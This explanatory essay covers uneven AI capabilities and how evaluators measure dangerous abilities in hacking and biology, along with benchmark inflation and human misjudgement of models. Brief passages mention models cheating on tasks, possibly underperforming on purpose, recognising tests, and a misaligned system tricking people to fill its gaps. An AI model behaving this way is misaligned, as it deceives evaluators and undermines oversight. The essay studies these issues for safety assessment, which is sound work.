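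Leading chatbots made a similar mistake when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told them he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which is good advice for most errands of 50 metres but would have left the car behind.

Companies have since corrected many of the faults pointed out in 2024 and early 2025, and the economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less optimistic. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is very fundamental. The two views are compatible, because a company can correct individual faults without fixing the weakness that causes them.

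### Whether the gaps will close

Many people expect the unevenness of AI's abilities to be temporary. Some of them think that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, grants that they may be right but gives four reasons to doubt it.

Toner expects slower progress on work that can't be quickly and automatically scored, such as a business strategy or a plan that gets three children into suitable summer camps. She expects the same where work depends on knowledge that is hard to give a model as text. A programmer can hand over a whole codebase, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to know which university portal does what, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to call for an exception. Toner also expects slower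 progress where someone is trying to trick the system, as in military work or anything open to the public internet, and where the work is physical. Her example of physical work is the lab of her husband, a chemist who builds his own apparatus, part of which had a takeaway container taped to it when she last visited.

Toner was talking about work in general, but her reasons also suggest which dangers might come first. Hacking has most of the features that make a task easy for AI. It is clear whether a break-in worked, the target's software is text, and the work isn't physical. The exception is that attackers face opponents, though they get to choose the time and place. A biological weapon would require skilled manual work, equipment and weeks of waiting for results, so AI would probably be less help with it for some time. Toner warns her audience not to assume that lasting unevenness means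 an uneventful future.

The kinds of gaps have also changed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. He concluded that it was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and that its remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try.

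The model's weaknesses showed when Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with several other AI systems, and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless course website with tests, and when he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not detected either one itself.

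凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes another of Mollick's experiments, in which Fable led a team of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick told Fable to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. When he checked a few days later, the agents had created a bureaucracy for the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

These are one professor's impressions, though he grades business plans for a living and is hard to fool about them. He also stopped one of the most interesting trials early, when Fable had designed a business and was ready to launch it, so he does not know whether Fable could have run the business. His remark about hallucinations also needs qualifying, because Fable could consult sources and had other agents check its claims, whereas some leading models still guess often when they answer from memory, as the AA-Omniscience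 results showed.

The new gaps protect less against catastrophe than the old ones did. Poor taste would not stop anyone from breaking into a power company's network. Poor judgement might spoil a long secret plan, which requires knowing when to wait and whom to trust. But poor judgement also makes accidents more likely, because an agent that can't tell when to stop will keep acting on an instruction it has misunderstood.

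### Why an average score is a poor measure of danger

Companies usually summarise a model's ability as an average score over many test questions. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with this by describing a high jumper who has cleared 85% of her attempts. That figure can't tell us whether she will clear the next bar, because it leaves out how high the bars were. We could predict this quite well if we knew that she can jump two metres. When they profiled six AI systems on separate abilities, such as memory and social understanding, they found larger differences between abilities than between model families.

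A further difficulty in judging danger is that a harmful project is a chain of tasks. If every task has to succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the separate success rates. For example, a system with success rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1 on the five steps of a project would have about a 7% chance of completing it.

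system alone: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

The system is excellent at four steps but weak at one, so it completes the project 7% of the time. Suppose a person takes over the weak step and succeeds nine times in ten.

system with helper: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The chance rises from 7% to 66%, although the system has not improved. The five original rates average 0.76, so a useful comparison is a second system with a success rate of 0.76 at every step.

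| System | Average rate | Project succeeds without help | Project succeeds when a helper does one step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.1) | 0.76 | 7% | 66% |
| Even (0.76 at every step) | 0.76 | 25% | 30% |

The two systems have the same average score. The even system is more than three times as likely as the uneven one to succeed alone, but with a helper the uneven system is more than twice as likely as the even one to succeed. Nobody could rank them by danger without knowing who would be working with them.

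Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, uses the same arithmetic to study the economic benefits of AI. Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If people can easily split a job into tasks and give each task to whichever of the person or the system does it better, the output is the product of the better of the two rates at each step. Coey points out that some messy jobs are hard to split. If a person has to hand over a whole bundle of tasks, including some the system does well and some it does badly, the gains shrink. A criminal using the system for a messy project would have the same difficulty.

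A step that the model does badly protects the public only until someone or something else can do it. That could be a person with the missing skill, a specialised program or a machine, and often it is the next model. Velikov, in *The Shape of AI*, summarises an essay in which Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. In Mollick's harmless example, AI had been poor at making presentations for years, largely because it was poor at making images. When Google released a much better image generator, good presentations followed almost at once.

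Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak ability. If a system can tell whether it has succeeded, and failing does no harm to its chances, a step that works 10% of the time will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. Hackers can often try again, but someone whose laboratory culture dies has lost days or weeks, and someone whose plot fails in public may be in prison.

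Uneven abilities therefore offer better protection against catastrophes caused by a misaligned system acting alone than against those caused by a competent person using an AI system. In misuse, a person is involved from the start and will take on whatever the system does badly. A misaligned system acting on its own would have to hire, trick or persuade someone to do those tasks, which adds a step that could fail.

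It would also be a mistake to treat an AI's brilliance at one step as proof that it is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not establish the rest. They add that blocking one step reduces the overall risk only if no other route leads around it, and that people could lose control of AI even if it did not surpass them in every field.

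### Hacking, where the weak step improved

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software, though some people suspected that the restricted release was marketing.

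Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, brought together the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It first separated two abilities that the announcement had treated as one. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out an exploit, a way to use the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

For exploits, the researchers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who had seen no difference between the two models had looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

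It is unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more because they were searching harder. A startup reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned.

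Earlier models were already good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was better at exploiting them, so the combined ability to find and exploit flaws improved by more than the curl result suggests. Exploiting flaws also helps with finding them, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

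The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could complete a whole attack on simulated networks, where each break-in has to lead to the next. Mythos Preview succeeded on one of these networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. An attacker who could make five independent attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. However, the simulations are easier to attack than a bank, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

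In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, dismissed the question of whether Mythos counted as AGI. He thought it probably didn't, and noted that ChatGPT couldn't reliably run a timer, but he wrote that "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

### Biology, where novices got stuck

AI models' results on biology exams were alarming in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But the exams could not measure whether an untrained person could use the model's knowledge to get results in a laboratory.

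*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

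Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest handicap and a substantial advantage, but it makes a very large advantage from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

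*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many people had gone wrong before the manual work began. The models had often given bad advice on a planning step that needed only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for one difficult task, 29 had a workable plan when they reached the bench, and 12 succeeded. These findings count against the natural explanation that the weak step was manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. The participants' opinions do support that explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

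The chain calculation helps separate the two obstacles. About 48% had a workable plan, and about 41% of those succeeded at the bench, so 20% succeeded overall. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and they had done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a good plan despite bad advice may also have been more able. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so at least part of the protection the trial measured came from errors that developers have since removed.

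The manual part is harder to assess. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people concerned with security rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Expert judgement takes years to acquire, they say, but beginners can learn basic techniques in weeks, as thousands of high-school and university students do. The trial supports this for cell culture, which more than half of the participants without AI managed. But it also counts against any simple version of the argument, because about 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks.

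A real attacker would face a harder task than the participants in some ways and an easier one in others. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not requiring anyone to combine the steps into a single project. But they studied only beginners working alone. A trained biologist with malicious intent would have the skills the beginners lacked and would be better at noticing bad advice.

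AI appears to help beginners more when the whole task is on a computer, as one would expect from the causes of unevenness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with AI were several times as accurate as those with only the internet. The critical review *Novice Uplift?* puts the accuracy rates at about 17% with AI and 5% without it, so even beginners with AI usually got the answer wrong.

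Machines may eventually take over some of the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where a user who can't handle a pipette can type a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals, restock supplies and deal with a few breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. For now, someone with harmful plans and no manual skill would have to get past the people who run such a laboratory, and the protection this gives depends on how carefully they check users' requests.

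## How tests can miss what a model is able to do

Saying that a model is weak at one step of a harmful project assumes that somebody measured its ability properly. An evaluator who reports that a model can't exploit a software flaw has only seen it fail with certain instructions, tools and a time limit. The same model might have succeeded under other conditions.

After experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a good answer proved the model had some piece of knowledge, but a bad answer did not prove the knowledge was missing, because a different prompt might have brought it out. For instance, GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when people put commas in the numbers, which changed how the text divided into tokens. Branwen compared careless testers to someone giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes them, since a child can very easily do badly on such a test but is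 unlikely to do well by accident.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but they had tested a version that a company had adapted for a text adventure game. When another researcher gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Davis also examined a prompt meant to stop GPT-3 from answering nonsense questions. When he added three examples and let the model reply "I don't know", it gave that reply to many quite easy questions. A prompt that brings out one ability can therefore suppress another, so a critic may fairly ask how well the model does when every question uses the same prompt.

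A bigger worry about Branwen's principle is that if every failure is the tester's fault, no result could ever count against a model. Branwen himself ruled out the usual causes, such as a bad prompt or an unlucky random choice of words, before considering that the model might be unable to do the task. The principle is useful only if evaluators can measure how much difference better conditions make.

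### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator can start by writing clearer instructions, adding solved examples to the prompt, and asking the model to reason in steps before answering. Performance may improve further with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, or with a better scaffold, the software that carries out the model's chosen action, shows the model the result and asks for the next action. The evaluator can also let the model work longer or make more attempts. Fine-tuning goes furthest, because it changes the model's parameters through a short round of extra training on examples of the task.

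Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put gains of this kind on a common scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement from a bigger model. If the original model took an amount *C* to train, and an unaided model that did equally well would take *C*′, then

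compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

| Technique | Gain | Kind of test | Added cost |
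|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | Language understanding | 5 to 50 times the computation per answer |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | Many benchmarks | 10 times the computation per answer |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | Facts, mathematics, dates | About 0.1% of the original training |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | Mathematics | About 0.05% of the original training, and 200 times the computation per answer |

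These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other people's published results instead of running their own experiments. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so adding them today presumably helps less than it did in 2023. The low cost of such improvements still matters for safety. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, so people who could never afford to build a leading model could afford to improve one.

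Putting more effort into testing a model doesn't always raise its score. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR misses much of the recent progress by testing models in its own scaffold, because that progress came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. The suspicion is reasonable, but when METR (2026) checked it in February, neither product beat METR's default scaffolds, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

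METR was comparing time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure is coarse. For example, METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a reply to the "bigger boat" critique, a member of METR explained that most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Two systems tested on the same tasks are therefore easier to compare than the interval's width suggests.

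### Letting a model work longer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got much larger gains by raising the limit on how many tokens a model could read and write during a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the set would take a person more than 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at almost all of the longest tasks even under the lower limit, so the tasks are too short to measure the limit of their ability.

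Token limits affect long tasks most. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A limit that allows a full attempt at short tasks stops the model partway through long ones, and the evaluator records a failure. A simulated attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. In an Epoch AI test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

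*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments by AISI and the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last few points were by far the most expensive. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about whether it is safe to release.

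Giving a model more tokens raises its scores much more in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and by about as much on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the researchers used only twelve of those. The gain was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, perhaps because the usual limit was already generous. It was also 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model had stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI's explanation is that extra work helps most where a model can check what it has done, for example by running its code, and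 a model can't test medical advice that way.

This partly answers the complaint that no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A score that stays flat while the limit rises a hundredfold is decent evidence that raising the limit further won't help, although a different scaffold or some fine-tuning still might. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

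### A hundred attempts at 5%

Repetition is the simplest kind of elicitation. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts scores poorly on a benchmark that allows only one. Given ten attempts, it succeeds at least once about 40% of the time, and given a hundred, 99.4% of the time. At $10 an attempt, a success would cost $200 on average. A model with a high error rate can therefore still be useful when somebody can recognise a success and afford the failures, as is often the case in hacking and mathematics.

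The formula is easy to misuse, because a model can average 5% in very different ways. Suppose a model scores 5% on a set of 100 tasks. It may have a 5% chance at each task, in which case a hundred attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or it may solve the same five tasks every time and never the other 95, in which case a hundred attempts leave the score at 5%. If it has a 10% chance at half the tasks and no chance at the rest, repeated attempts can raise the score to only about 50%. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by running each task repeatedly.

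A model's repeated attempts at a problem often resemble one another. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit as many answers as it liked within a single run, and stopped the run when it kept giving essentially the same answer. When the models got no feedback on whether their answers were correct, more than nine runs in ten on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended in such repetition. Starting afresh helps on some tests. Dividing the same total number of tokens among ten separate runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the researchers divided the tokens, because a hard proof or calculation may need one long run.

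Failures can also have consequences. If an intruder's AI system succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then lock the intruder out for good, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) of being caught.

chance of succeeding before being caught = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%

Even with unlimited attempts, the intruder succeeds about a third of the time. If every failure alerted the defenders, the figure would fall to 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

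Finally, someone has to identify which attempt worked. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 5% of the time, the checker passes 5 correct answers and about 4.75 wrong ones in every 100, so nearly half of the answers it accepts are wrong. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of a perfect checker on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't.

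Even the 9.3 is generous, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later abandoned. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient asking for advice has no answer key to pick out the better answer, so they would be left with the model's final one.

### Passing the test without doing the job

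Benchmarks can also make a model look more able than it is. Mitchell warned about giving exams to models that have memorised much of the internet, but memorisation is only one cause of inflated scores.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement. METR chose 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers (the people who look after the code) an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted each task without seeing the tests the human programmer had written. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, one per task, to see whether the projects could have used them without changes.

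None of the 15 submissions was usable as it stood. Four had passed all the tests, but each of these lacked adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. One of the four also had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and METR's staff made them without help from the maintainers.

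In March, METR (2026) published a larger follow-up study, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written code that the same projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the models' automatic scores were still about 24 points too high, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

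METR was careful not to call this a limit on the models' ability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The automatic score overstated how useful the code was, but the models might have done better than the human verdict suggested if they had been given a second try.

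Whether the automatic score or the reviewers' standards are more useful for judging danger depends on what the code is for. Maintainers reject undocumented code because other people will have to work on it for years. A criminal's program may need to run only once, in which case documentation doesn't matter. The automatic score may therefore sometimes be the better guide to the risk of misuse. The reviewers' standards matter more for a system that would have to build and maintain something large without human help.

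SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Some of its errors understated what models could do, and others overstated it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

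Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of a problem or its official solution from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software.

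Faults like these can partly cancel out, so a total score can look believable even when individual tasks are marked wrongly. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct work and others because they accept incomplete work. The paper withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score only about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

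### What a failed test allows an evaluator to say

A single success is good evidence of ability once the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers, lax scoring and cheating. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task with the prompts, tools, tokens and number of attempts it was given. How strongly it also suggests that the model can't do the task depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get it to succeed.

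A model can fail every attempt in a small test and still be able to do the task. AISI usually makes five attempts at each task. A model with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so five failures can't rule out a success rate that high. To rule out success rates above 5% with the same confidence, an evaluator would need 59 failures in a row, all under conditions as good as a determined user could arrange.

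Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. METR therefore considers evidence beyond test scores. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and detected cheating on many tasks. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the measurements might be misleading. When METR later judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk from the model's own actions, it again relied partly on the model's reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation. Relying on OpenAI is sensible because the company knows things outsiders cannot test, but it makes METR's conclusion depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI reports.

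Davidson and colleagues propose that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections while a model still tests somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends on who has access to the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for new techniques and repeat the tests when one appears. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model or build a better scaffold for it years later, and the company can't withdraw the model if it then succeeds at tasks it failed in testing.

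## What people conclude from fluent answers and foolish mistakes

Professional evaluators can give a model the same task dozens of times before they judge it. Most people rely on a few conversations and the news, and fill in the rest from their experience of other people. That experience is a poor guide to a system whose abilities are uneven. It leads people to misjudge what a model can do, expecting too much when it writes well and too little after it makes a silly mistake.

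*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a single answer. They showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. Then they revealed how a model had answered a different question and asked whether people wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to keeping track of footballers who swap positions. Because most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, they concentrated on pairs that probably would, and collected 18,972 examples.

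They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted that errors would change opinions more often than successes, with an average probability of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some of the changes were mistakes. People who saw an unnamed model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a simple sum. Llama-2, a model from Meta, got the same economics question right and the sum wrong.

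To compare eight models, the researchers used a score that rewards trust in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. If people give a model a probability *b* of answering a question correctly, the score is

*b* if the answer is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. At α = 1, a person uses the model whenever success is more likely than not, while at α = 99 they insist on 99% confidence. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best at α = 1, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, the weakest model. At α = 99, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. GPT-4's good answers had apparently raised people's expectations even for questions it would get wrong.

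The reversal is less alarming than it sounds, because the difference is tiny and the score at the higher setting mostly reflects how much people doubt the answers that turn out wrong. For both models, people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The rescaling also removes the effect of the number of errors, so making far fewer mistakes does not improve a model's score. The researchers also relied on BERT's predictions of what people would believe about each model. Their result is decent evidence that people could not tell where a better model would fail, but not that GPT-4 would have done more damage than Alpaca. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with 2026 models.

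### Baby food and car seats

Failing an easy problem reveals more about a person's ability than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge machines this way. They collected 414 school mathematics problems and measured how many people got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

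The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. People expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems people find hard, but only about half as strongly as they expected a person to. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Raux told Zaino, in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, that people overreact "to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

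A further experiment tested whether people correct this with practice. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both the easy and the hard half, while human solvers were right 78% of the time on the easy half and 23% on the hard half. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones. But someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity would conclude that an AI that beats people on hard problems is cleverer than they are, and so better at easy problems too.

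When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when they called it a black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier and larger sample, calling it a black box also made this mistake less common, but it did not make the best choice more common, perhaps because participants had misjudged which problems were hard.

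One can work out from the success rates what each mistake costs. Out of 20 problems, the best choice would solve 14.4 on average.

AI does everything: (10 × 0.66) + (10 × 0.66) = 13.2

people do everything: (10 × 0.78) + (10 × 0.23) = 10.1

Someone who trusts the AI too much therefore solves about one fewer problem, while someone who refuses to use it solves about four fewer. This comparison assumes that wrong answers are useless but harmless. If they did harm, too much trust could easily be the worse mistake.

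Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. Dewey matches each question to a list of answers that people have checked in advance, and sometimes it picks the wrong one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is as useless as advice about the best brand of baby food, but only the second would make us doubt a human adviser. The researchers showed 451 parents real errors like the first and 454 parents real errors like the second, which other parents had judged equally useless. Trust fell 75% further after the stranger errors. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the milder ones, even though parents had rated most of Dewey's answers highly useful.

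A newer experiment found less of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the errors were in simple diagrams and 25 when they were in complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

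The errors in simple diagrams did lower what people said they expected of AI. Five such errors also clearly lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the result fits the idea that people stop being shocked by odd mistakes once they know AI makes them. It may also matter that botching a diagram with three boxes is less baffling than recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat.

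People also reacted surprisingly little to the number of errors. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool fails one time in ten, and 25 cents if it fails half the time. Bids fell by only 6 cents between those two failure rates, although the value fell by 20. People's doubts about their own ability to write the instructions might explain part of this.

### Long explanations

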